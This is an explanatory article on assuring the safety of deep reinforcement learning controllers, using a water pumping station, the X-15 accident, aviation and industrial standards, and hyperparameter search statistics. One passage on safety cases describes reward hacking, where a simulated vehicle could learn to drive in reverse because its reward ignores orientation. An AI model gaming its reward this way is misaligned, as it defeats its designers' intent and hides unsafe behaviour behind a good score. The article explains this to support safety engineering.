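# Safety assurance for deep reinforcement learning: testing before deployment and safety while learning in operation

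## How deep reinforcement learning works and what must be shown safe

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose actions by trial and error. The network receives a description of its surroundings and outputs an action. A number called the reward then scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with better results more likely. Researchers have used the method to play board and video games, move robot arms, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in a fusion reactor.

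A mistake during training only wastes time in a game, but in a car, an aircraft or a waterworks it can injure people or wreck equipment. Engineers in these fields therefore usually train and tune the network away from live use, test it on a range of situations, and then deploy it with its learned values fixed. Safety assurance means showing, by argument and evidence, that such a system is safe enough for its job. Whether a system can also be safe while it keeps learning in operation is disputed.

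### A pumping station as an example

*The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) frames pump scheduling at a real water utility as a reinforcement learning problem. Four pumps of different sizes lift treated water into two elevated tanks that behave as a single tank ten metres deep. Normally at most one pump runs at a time. Safe operation requires keeping at least three metres of water in the tank in reserve for unexpected events. The operators also want to save electricity, avoid constantly switching the pumps, and let the water level rise and fall enough to keep the water fresh.

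A controller for this station makes a choice every minute. The *state* is the situation at that moment: the tank level, the current consumption, the time of day, the month, and which pump ran a minute ago. In practice, the controller's inputs capture only part of the situation. A burst main, for example, does not show up in them until consumption jumps or the tank level starts to fall. The *action* is to run one of the four pumps or none. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. In deep reinforcement learning, that rule is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. With different weights, the controller may start a different pump at the same tank level and hour.

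The agent also receives a *reward* every minute. Donâncio and colleagues combined a term for pumping efficiency, a term that discourages switching and overuse of any one pump, and a penalty for bad tank levels. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Training aims to maximize the expected return. Even at γ = 0.99, with one-minute steps, a penalty six hours away counts for less than 3% of its full value, so a tank running dry at 6 a.m. has little effect on a decision made at midnight.

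A *training run* typically starts from random weights. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic algorithm. The current policy acts for a while, and the computer records the states, actions and rewards. The computer then estimates which actions led to a better return than usual and moves the weights a small step in the direction that makes those actions more probable: new weights = old weights + α × estimated gradient, where α is the learning rate. The cycle then repeats with the new policy.

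Improvement of this kind depends on *exploration*, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. The simplest method is to choose an action at random a small fraction of the time. At 10%, a controller that acts every minute would make about 144 random choices a day, while the station's human operators generally use each pump at most once a day. Donâncio and colleagues note that constant random switching conflicts with protecting the pumps, and that deliberately seeking unfamiliar states can lead to tank levels that break the safety constraint.

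Chance affects a training run through the starting weights, the random actions and the order of the data. A *random seed* is the number that initializes the computer's random generator and so determines all three. A second run that differs only in its seed ends with different weights, and the resulting policy may behave differently in some situations. *Hyperparameters* are the settings that engineers choose before the run, such as the learning rate or the share of random actions, whereas training produces the weights. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) states that widely used learning systems have dozens of hyperparameters and that performance is extremely sensitive to them. Developers therefore tend to train many policies under different settings and keep the one that scores best, a practice known as hyperparameter search.

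Deep reinforcement learning has a clear appeal for water companies. In one task from *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a suite of simulated real-world problems, a deep reinforcement learning controller turned the pumps of a town's water network on and off. It did better than the network's default control rules at meeting demand while avoiding overflow. But the town was simulated, so an overflow could do no harm.

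### What "offline" and "online" mean

Machine learning researchers and safety regulators use "online" and "offline" differently. For researchers, online reinforcement learning means that a policy improves by interacting with an environment and collecting fresh data, as Levine and colleagues define it. That environment may well be a simulator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, uses online learning to mean that the model's parameters change continuously during operation, and offline learning to mean that developers freeze the model at the end of development. A pump policy trained on a million simulated days and then deployed with fixed weights is therefore a product of online reinforcement learning to a researcher but of offline learning to EASA. This confusion is becoming a practical problem because EASA (2026) has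 released for comment a draft third issue that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning.

*Learning in operation* means changing a policy's weights with data from live use. A *fixed policy* keeps the same weights while in use.

"Offline" can also describe either training or evaluation. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the algorithm learns only from a recorded dataset, such as the three years of minute-by-minute logs from the pumping station. In *offline evaluation*, engineers assess a policy before live use, using a simulator, a test site or recorded data. Estimating from one policy's records how another would have performed is called off-policy evaluation. A policy can be trained offline without being evaluated offline, and vice versa. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), for example, defines the goal of offline reinforcement learning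 as the highest expected reward "when evaluated online in the environment".

Published results blur the matter further. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, sorted the field's practices into four settings:

- train one policy from records and deploy it unchanged;
- train several, try them out in the target environment, and deploy the best;
- deploy one of several and switch among them according to live performance;
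- deploy one policy and keep adjusting its weights on new data.

They found that many papers implicitly follow the second practice while reporting their methods as purely offline. The target environment in a benchmark is a simulator, but at a waterworks it would be the actual tank, and each trial of a bad candidate would affect people's water supply. Switching among ready-made policies is also hard to classify. No weights change, but the network in control may differ from one day to the next, which for safety purposes is close to an update.

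### Three things one might try to show safe

Suppose the waterworks requires at least three metres of water in the tank. An engineer might try to show that one fixed policy is safe, meaning that its weights, if left unchanged, maintain that level in all the conditions the station is meant to work in. Or the engineer might try to show that replacing the old weights with new ones does not make the station less safe. The most ambitious claim is that the tank will stay at or above three metres throughout learning, under every intermediate policy that runs the pumps and during exploratory actions.

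Showing that one of these claims holds does not show that the others do. For example, a policy may have kept the tank at a safe level for years. Then, after three mild weeks of learning in operation, an update changes the weights so that the policy favours the smallest pump, which uses the least power. On the first hot day, the tank drops to two metres, which is unsafe.

An update can do damage even when the old and new policies are each safe on their own. Suppose policy A lets the tank run down through the evening and refills it after midnight, while policy B fills it in the evening and rests the pumps overnight. Either policy keeps the required three metres of water if it runs from the start. But if B takes over from A at midnight, when the tank is at its lowest, the morning peak in demand arrives before any refill. A test that always began with a well-filled tank would miss this problem.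 In the set-up of Donâncio and colleagues, each day begins at the level where the previous one ended, so a policy has to cope with different starting levels.

A safe update also does not guarantee a safe policy. If the station broke its three-metre rule on ten days a year with the old weights and breaks it on five with the new ones, the update was an improvement, but the policy is still unsafe.

Neither safety during learning nor safety of the final policy guarantees the other. The policy on day 90 may be excellent even though the policy on day 4 emptied the tank. Every policy that acted during a mild spring may have kept the level up, while the last of them, fixed in June, fails in the first heatwave because nothing like it occurred during learning. Small risks also accumulate over many updates. If a check wrongly passes an unsafe update one time in a hundred, that might be tolerable for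 a single update. Over a hundred such updates, if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe policy reaches the pumps is about 63%.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to choose hyperparameters for a controller that would learn in live use, with a water treatment plant as their example. Much research covers how to estimate a fixed policy's performance from logs, but this controller's policy would change as it learned. They therefore built a model of the environment from the logs and let the controller learn inside it. The method is limited as a guide to safety. Each hyperparameter setting gets only a limited number of steps in the model, so the model imitates only early learning. The basic score is also an average return over the learning period, which a brief disastrous failure might barely change.

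### Safety cases, and why reward is not a measure of safety

Whichever claim engineers choose, they usually present it in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes the *operational design domain*, the declared conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the pumps, these conditions might be that daily demand does not exceed some maximum and that all four pumps are in working order. The safety case does not cover operation outside those conditions.

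Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, worked through such an argument for a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. They set the requirements before training. The development team then tested its policy on random layouts. A separate verification team ran trials under a plan the developers could not access, and some of these trials started the vehicle close to the obstacle.

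| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 random trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | Verifiers' 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones (average) | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The policy passed on random layouts but failed two requirements near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans. The evidence in this example also falls well short of the claims it is meant to support. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it is too imprecise to establish that the true rate is at least 60%. The 57.6% rate over 250 trials is similarly weak evidence that the rate is below 60% near the obstacle. The requirement on unsafe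 zones limits the time the vehicle spends there, but the evidence is an average, so many individual missions could have exceeded the limit.

The reward is separate from every row in the table. In training, the vehicle earned reward for getting closer to the goal and lost 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The reward did not depend on which way the vehicle faced, so Imrie and colleagues point out that it might learn always to drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy scores well on the reward function through behaviour that its designers did not want. Designers could not detect this behaviour from a rising reward curve.

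Even without any such surprise, a reward mixes safety with other aims. In one of the pump reward functions, the penalty is 5 points a minute for being half a metre below the safe level, and nearly 6 for running a pump that has already run for five hours that day. The three-metre rule can therefore be traded off against other penalties, and a policy that occasionally dips into the reserve can earn a higher return than one that never does. An operator can't tell from the return alone which of the two policies is running the station.

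### Four views and three questions

The established view is that engineers should finish training before deployment, test the resulting policy and then freeze it. Some researchers prefer to build safety into the learning algorithm, for instance through a constrained Markov decision process, in which the system maximises reward while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. Others propose leaving the learning algorithm unchanged and adding a safety filter, a separate component that checks every action and replaces any that could lead to harm. Still others would let the system learn from live data but apply each update only after it is approved.

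Much of the disagreement is about whether tests before deployment predict safety in operation, whether anyone can guarantee safety while a system is still learning, and whether a fixed policy becomes less safe as conditions drift from those it learned in.

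## The case for fixing the policy before use

Certifiers who insist on a fixed policy are concerned with what anyone can know about a system when it acts, even though they can accept that learning in operation might improve it. If a controller's weights change after testing, engineers have tested a different controller from the one in use.

### Why evidence lapses when weights change

The argument has four steps:

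1. A test shows how a policy with one particular set of weights acts in the situations tested.
2. The same weights help determine the action in every situation, so an update made in response to one situation can change the action in any other.
3. Test results for the old weights therefore do not show how the policy will act with the new ones.
4. A policy that keeps changing in use is therefore in service without evidence that it is safe.

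The case for fixing the policy depends heavily on a neural network using the same weights across situations. If the pump controller were instead a lookup table with a separate entry for each combination of tank level, demand and hour, learning on a mild evening would change only the entries for mild evenings, and engineers could keep their test results for all the others.

A toy controller with three adjustable numbers shows the effect. It runs the largest pump whenever this score is above zero:

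score = 2 × shortfall + 1 × demand − 5

Shortfall is how many metres the water in the tank is below its preferred level, and demand is in hundreds of cubic metres an hour. Suppose leaving the pump off on a mild evening saves more electricity than the learning algorithm predicted. The algorithm then lowers the score for mild evenings by changing each number in the formula in proportion to its influence on that score. With a step size of 0.25, the formula becomes 1.75 × shortfall + 0.5 × demand − 5.25.

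| | Shortfall | Demand | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild evening | 1 | 2 | −1 (pump off) | −2.5 (pump off) |
| Hot evening | 1 | 4 | 1 (pump on) | −1.5 (pump off) |

The controller behaves as it did before on mild evenings, so operators notice nothing, but on a hot evening it now leaves the largest pump off when the town needs it. The score for the hot evening also changed more than the score for the mild one, although the algorithm had no data from hot evenings.

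Deep networks behave similarly for small steps. Let g(x) list how strongly each weight affects the score in situation x. A step that lowers the score in situation x₀ changes the score in situation x by about −α g(x)·g(x₀), where α is the step size and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the example, the lists are (1, 2, 1) for the mild evening and (1, 4, 1) for the hot one, so the score changes by −0.25 × 10 = −2.5. Engineers can calculate this change for any two situations they think of, but they can't list every situation in which the pumps will run.

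Old test evidence may not hold after even a tiny update. The update often changes the score only slightly, but if the score was just above zero, that can be enough to switch a pump off. Each action also affects the next situation. One different choice at midnight leaves a different tank level at one o'clock, and by morning the controller may be in a state that no test covered.

Still, "without evidence" is too strong. A good record under the old weights is some reason to expect good behaviour under slightly different ones, especially if engineers can limit how far any action could change. The argument does establish that applying the old evidence to the new weights needs to be justified, and that the small size of the change is not enough justification by itself.

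Fixing the weights also lets evidence accumulate. To be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than one in a thousand scenarios, engineers need about 3,000 independent, randomly drawn scenarios without a failure. They run this test once for a fixed policy, but a policy that updates every night would need 3,000 new scenarios each time. That may be practical in a simulator but is not feasible at a real waterworks. Ten years of safe service are also evidence that a fixed policy is safe, as long as conditions stay similar. If the policy had updated every night, those ten years would cover about 3,650 different policies, each with one night's record.

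A fixed policy also makes accidents easier to investigate. Investigators can load the weights that were in control, replay the recorded inputs and look for the fault, and whatever they find applies to every copy in service. If a hundred aircraft had each learned separately, a fault in one might be absent from the others, or harder to find in them.

### Where the other views disagree

Researchers who want to build safety into the learning algorithm argue that safety evidence can cover more than one policy. If a proof covers every policy the algorithm can produce, it remains valid however often the weights change. Certifiers would then check whether the proof's assumptions hold at the real plant.

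Advocates of a safety filter argue that safety need not rest on evidence about the policy. If a fixed component starts a pump whenever the tank level approaches three metres, engineers can test that component once and let the policy behind it change freely. EASA, the European aviation regulator, accepts similar reasoning for some AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". However, checking a tool's output at a desk is much easier than checking a controller's action in the second before it takes effect.

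Advocates of approving each update, as the US Food and Drug Administration's change control plans allow for medical devices, agree that safety evidence no longer applies once the weights change. But they argue that a changing policy can still have evidence for every version in service, because each version could pass its own tests before it controls anything.

Another objection is that test results depend on the test conditions as well as the policy's weights. If operating conditions drift from those tested, the results may no longer be valid evidence that the policy is safe, even if the policy itself hasn't changed.

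### The X-15 and adaptive flight control

Engineers flew controllers that adjusted themselves in flight long before deep reinforcement learning. The best-known failure of such a controller involved the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The X-15 climbed to the edge of space, where the air was too thin to steer in, then glided back down into air dense enough to tear it apart. The same tail movement therefore had very different effects at different points in a flight.

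An automatic control system for such an aircraft needs the right *gain*, which is how strongly it moves the control surfaces in response to a given rotation. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the system overcorrects and the aircraft oscillates. Honeywell's MH-96 system, installed in the third X-15, found the right gain by a form of trial and error. It raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared in the signals to the control surfaces, and lowered it when the oscillation grew past a threshold. This kept the gain close to the highest value at which the aircraft was stable.

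On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to about 266,000 feet. During the climb, electrical interference from an onboard experiment disturbed the control system and the flight computer. The aircraft then drifted off its heading. A cockpit instrument was showing roll, but Adams apparently read it as sideslip, so his corrections turned the nose further from the direction of flight. The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

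Pilots had no established technique for recovering the X-15 from a supersonic spin, but the aircraft came out of this one, upside down and in a steep dive. The MH-96 then began a violent oscillation in pitch. The air was thickening quickly, so the system needed to reduce its gain, but it failed to do so. The control surfaces were already moving as fast as their actuators allowed. The aircraft broke up at roughly 60,000 feet, killing Adams, the only pilot to die in 199 X-15 flights.

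The accident board mostly blamed events before the dive. It found that Adams had let the aircraft drift off its heading, probably because of distraction, the misread instrument and possibly vertigo. The adaptive gain therefore did not cause the spin. It may have removed Adams's last chance of recovery, but nobody can be sure that a fixed gain would have done better in a dive that no engineer had planned for.

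The aircraft had made 64 earlier free flights with the MH-96, including the highest of the programme. Those flights gave little indication of how the gain mechanism would behave after a spin, when the oscillation it used as a signal had grown too large for the actuators to follow. The lesson for certifiers is that a mechanism that adapts well in familiar conditions can adapt wrongly in a rare emergency.

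The MH-96 can be described as either a changing system or a fixed policy with a memory, because its gain changed in flight but Honeywell's rule for adjusting the gain did not. Many modern neural policies also have an internal memory, so they may act differently with the same weights and sensor readings, depending on what happened earlier. Fixing the weights does not remove this kind of adaptation, so testers have to vary the history leading up to a situation as well as the situation itself.

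Nearly half a century later, engineers from Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT studied for NASA how regulators might certify adaptive and intelligent systems. Their report, *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), found that adaptive systems are hard to certify because civil aviation certification assumes that developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before operation. For an adaptive system, developers would have to specify how far and how fast it may change, and verify its behaviour at every stage of adaptation it could reach. A simulator could cover the 100,000 combinations of 1,000 flight conditions and 100 possible gain settings, but a network with a million adjustable weights has far too many possible settings to list.

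### What aviation regulators accept

Neural networks are hard to certify even when they stay fixed. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of European and American rules by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that conventional certification traces each requirement to the code that implements it, then checks that the tests have exercised all the code. Nobody can trace a requirement to an individual weight. The coverage check also becomes meaningless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

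EASA calls its approach *learning assurance*, which Issue 02 of its concept paper (March 2024) defines as the planned and systematic work of showing, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, handle new inputs, and remain robust. Much of the effort therefore moves from checking the code to checking that the data are correct, complete, and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate.

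This EASA guidance covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and includes some early objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later issue, although the general requirements for safety and security assessment apply to every kind of learning. The model must be "frozen" at approval. EASA also said it would initially refuse machine learning in components at assurance levels A and B, the two highest. Aviation's assurance levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

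Some of EASA's detailed requirements tie evidence closely to the exact system tested. Developers must document how they convert a trained model to run on the aircraft's computer and demonstrate that the conversion does not degrade its behaviour. They must also be able to trace each version of a model to a known dataset and training set-up. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that if developers change the computer that runs the model, they must analyse which objectives to reassess, and the earlier certification does not automatically carry over. Changing the model's weights would presumably also require reassessment, since even running the same weights on new hardware can.

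The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reached the same position. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which does not change after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. Its first approvals are for learned AI. As a trial case, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot, and the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough. They had picked a function at level D, one step above the bottom of the scale, because the pilot can ignore the suggestion.

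The two regulators differ on where the evidence should come from. EASA relies heavily on evidence from the development process. The FAA has told industry that a draft international standard for machine learning in aircraft concentrates too much on process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants measurements of the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. Any update to the model makes all of these measurements out of date. Process-based assurance is in principle more compatible with learning in operation, because a regulator could try to approve the process that produces the updates, though EASA has not done so thus far.

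EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. EASA told a trade magazine, in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, that at this stage continuous or online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified ...". Developers are to train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled and documented change process, while monitoring in service detects any loss of performance. EASA described the restriction as a deliberate boundary within which innovation can develop, though the words "at this stage" suggest it could be relaxed later.

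According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a drone website, the proposal's scope excludes online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. This doesn't forbid them, but the practical result is much the same because developers would have no specifications to comply with. The summary also describes the proposal as focused on supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning among the challenges for later. Under this draft, even a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would lack a clear path to approval.

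EASA published proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, the draft that covers reinforcement learning, on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. EASA says that the draft also covers symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. A concept paper is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system. EASA aims instead to keep the uncertainty within bounds by declaring the conditions in which the system may operate and adding safeguards. Developers must justify the completeness of their scenarios as well as their training data. This suits reinforcement learning, where a policy usually learns from simulated situations instead of a fixed dataset. The essay also describes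 "shadow operations", in which a system runs alongside real operations to gather evidence.

A regulator could assess an agent trained by reinforcement learning without deciding whether to accept systems that keep learning in operation, provided the agent's policy is fixed before use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an experimental agent that learned in a simulator, where it received the positions of aircraft in a sector and earned rewards for goals such as keeping them safely apart. In the trial, it worked on live traffic data with a fixed policy and did not communicate directly with pilots.

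The rules are unfinished. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the public comment period on the 2025 proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come.

### Industrial and road-vehicle standards

Outside aviation, people often cite IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, as a reason to keep AI out of safety functions. The standard grades safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4 (the most demanding). In the second edition (2010), a table of software design techniques in Part 3 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration" as not recommended at levels 2 to 4, and makes no recommendation for or against them at level 1.

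Both entries cover only what a system does after something has gone wrong. The first covers AI that diagnoses and corrects faults. The second covers moving functions onto whatever hardware still works, as when a controller at the waterworks loses one of its computers and redistributes its tasks among the others. Neither entry addresses a neural network that runs the pumps in normal operation. Developers may also still use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it and the safety assessor agrees.

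The standard's ordinary rules on modifying software are more relevant to learning in operation. Before changing safety-related software, engineers need an authorised request and an analysis of how the change could affect safety, and they must then repeat the affected stages of development and testing. If a change of weights counts as a software modification, a controller that updates itself every night would break these rules with each update. A neural network's weights determine nearly everything it does, so it is hard to argue that they are data, like a thermostat's setting, and that only the learning algorithm is software.

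ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, similarly requires carmakers to analyse the safety impact of a change before they make it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this framework to AI in vehicles and includes measures for after release, such as monitoring cars in the field. A carmaker can therefore use data from the road to train a better model, provided it assesses the new model before sending it to customers' cars.

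## How hyperparameter search and scenario testing supply the evidence

Before engineers can freeze a policy, they must find a good enough one through a hyperparameter search and gather evidence of how it behaves through scenario tests. Both methods run policies in simulated situations and record the results, so they are easy to confuse, but a score used to select a policy is poor evidence that the policy is safe.

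### Why one training run is not enough

Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a reader could have taken them for the results of different algorithms.

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made 100 runs on each of 59 simulated control tasks. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, failed in 30% of its runs on a task of swinging a pendulum upright. The average plus or minus one standard deviation, a common summary of such results, gave a range that excluded the failed runs. They therefore prefer to report the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs. On 21 tasks that four algorithms could all learn to some degree, this gap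 averaged 29% of the possible score range for PPO and 12% for the steadiest algorithm. In their supervised learning experiments, the gap never exceeded 5%.

Chance can matter as much in a medical task. *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) describes a policy that assigns doses in simulated early-stage drug trials. Across five seeds, the policy picked the correct dose from about 54% to 58% of the time, a wider spread than sampling error in the tests would explain.

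An engineer who will deploy one frozen policy can discard failed training runs and lose only computing time, but when a system learns in live use, a bad run can itself be a safety problem.

The settings usually matter even more than the seed. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports on policies trained from recorded data with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. Changing the settings caused more variation than changing the seed in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, however, both caused about the same amount of variation. On tasks with continuous actions, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 of 200 trials. A search therefore moves past bad settings quickly, but after that a lucky seed contributes about as much to the top score as the settings do.

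Algorithms that perform better may still need a hyperparameter search. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that several techniques for rescaling the training signal improved performance but also made it more sensitive to hyperparameter settings.

### A search, step by step

At the pumping station, a search might go as follows:

1. Engineers choose which settings to vary and over what range, such as learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001.
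2. They draw 20 combinations at random and train a policy from each with five different seeds, which makes 100 policies.
3. They run every policy on the same tuning scenarios, for example 1,000 simulated days.
4. They discard any policy that lets the tank fall below three metres, and keep whichever of the others uses the least electricity.
5. They freeze the chosen weights and test the policy on new scenarios that played no part in the search.

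Engineers draw combinations of hyperparameters at random because trying them all would take too much computation. Seven settings with three values each make 2,187 combinations. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found that automated search could match or beat careful hand tuning with less than a twelfth of the training runs. One of the more reliable methods they tried trains many combinations briefly and continues only with the most promising.

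If the search also varies the reward function, step 3 should score all candidates by the same measures, such as the number of minutes the tank is below three metres, rather than by their rewards. Suppose one candidate is trained with a penalty of 5 points for each minute the tank is low, and another with a penalty of 1 point. The second could earn a higher return under its own reward function even if it let the tank run low more often.

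Eimer and colleagues also showed why a final test needs fresh random seeds. In their Acrobot task, a two-part arm has to swing its tip up to a certain height, and the score is the number of steps this takes. An automated search using a single seed found settings that took about 71 steps, but when they retrained with those settings on ten new seeds, the average was 341. Tuning on more seeds helped in some cases. Random search's average on new seeds fell from 137 steps to 99 when the search used three seeds instead of one, but the method that had reached 71 steps did no better on new seeds when it was tuned on more seeds.

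Some researchers now routinely use separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, numbers its tuning seeds from 100,000 so that none can reappear in the evaluation. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that using more than about five seeds adds little precision on most tasks, but that using only a few can make the results look steadier than they are.

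The Acrobot result is about hyperparameter settings, because Eimer and colleagues trained a new policy for each seed. If a waterworks freezes one network, its safety doesn't depend on whether the same settings would have produced worse networks with other seeds. That matters when engineers retrain, perhaps with another year of data, and expect the old settings to work again. For the frozen policy, the search and the final test have to use different seeds to generate the daily demand, starting tank level and pump faults in each scenario.

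### How a search can pass an unsafe policy

Suppose a policy must succeed on at least 60% of missions, and a search produces 20 candidates that each have a true success rate of 58%. Engineers test each candidate on 1,000 missions and accept any that scores 60% or more.

The standard deviation of one candidate's score is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. A candidate passes if its score exceeds its true rate by at least 2 points, which happens about 10% of the time. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one inadequate policy passes. The best of the 20 scores is about 61% on average, although every candidate's true rate is 58%.

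A second test on fresh scenarios removes most of this error. An inadequate policy selected by luck in the first test again has about a 10% chance of passing, so the probability that an inadequate policy passes both tests is about 9%.

The calculation assumes that chance affects each candidate's score independently. If the candidates all face the same 1,000 scenarios, their scores tend to rise and fall together, and the 88% is too high. But the search then favours policies that happen to suit those scenarios, which is another reason to retest on different ones. The calculation also assumes that the candidates are equally good. In practice, some are much better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually real.

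More trials also help. With 10,000 trials per candidate, the chance that any of the 20 passes by luck falls to about 0.05%. Running that many trials is practical in a fast simulator.

A verification test, like a tuning test, becomes weaker evidence if engineers respond to each failure by training another policy and trying again. If ten inadequate policies each have a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes, even if the verifiers draw new scenarios every time. The verifiers therefore need to know how many attempts there have been and require a higher score as the number grows.

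### Tuning from recorded data

A waterworks without a good simulator may have only its logs for judging policies. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose among trained policies without running any of them. They trained 256 policies from recorded data for each of several simulated robot tasks. They ranked the policies using only the recorded data, then ran them all to check the ranking.

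Many training algorithms also produce a *critic*, a second network that estimates the return from each action. Choosing the policy whose critic predicts the highest return is convenient but unreliable. Paine and colleagues found that the critics overestimated returns on every task, and on tasks with a humanoid robot, the algorithm with the highest predicted returns performed worst. That algorithm trains its policy to choose actions for which the critic predicts high returns. If the critic overestimates the return from an action that is missing from the records, no data exist to correct the error, and the policy learns to take that action.

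Paine and colleagues got better results by training a fresh critic for each finished policy, a method called fitted Q evaluation. For each recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate for the action taken towards r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and π(s′) is the action the policy being judged would take there. The fresh critics overestimated much less, especially for policies that stayed close to the recorded behaviour.

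Later results were mixed. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) reports that fitted Q evaluation could not usefully rank policies on two datasets from Atari games, although the data was not designed to be difficult. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced another method, whose predictions correlated strongly with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where the two methods could be compared, the new method achieved a strong correlation on six and fitted Q evaluation on four. These methods are useful for narrowing down candidates but too unreliable to serve as safety evidence.

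The problem is different if the controller will keep learning after deployment. Wang and colleagues, in *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, let such a controller learn inside a model built from logs and designed to stay realistic over thousands of steps. The model finds the few recorded situations most similar to the current one, picks one at random with a preference for the closest, and uses what happened next. Because it only reproduces recorded outcomes, it never produces an impossible tank level, or a burst main unless the logs contain one.

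Wang and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong the model's estimate of total reward can be. If the reward per step is between 0 and 1 and the model predicts rewards perfectly, the error over T steps is at most εT²/2, where ε bounds the model's error in the probabilities of what happens next. With ε = 0.001, the limit over 100 steps is 5 points out of a possible 100. Over 10,000 steps, about a week at the pumping station, the limit is 50,000 points. That is more than the 10,000 points possible, so it guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that the growth with T² is a serious limitation. In practice the error may be much smaller than the limit.

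Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, ran the first industrial test of this approach, at a water treatment plant in Drayton Valley, Canada. The learning system only predicted sensor readings and had no control over the plant. With a week of data, models based on similar recorded situations generally ranked the learning rates correctly, while neural network models tended to fail after 50 to 100 steps. When conditions had changed over several months, even the models based on recorded situations could not reliably identify which learning rate would suit the new conditions, which makes it hard to choose settings for a system's whole working life.

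### Choosing the scenarios

The simplest way to choose test scenarios is to draw them at random from the operational design domain. For the pumps, each draw would set the season, the demand, the starting tank level and which pumps are out of order. If the draws match how often these conditions occur in service, the share of tests that fail estimates the failure rate in service. But conditions that are rare in service will also be rare in the tests, so a thousand random days may not include a burst main.

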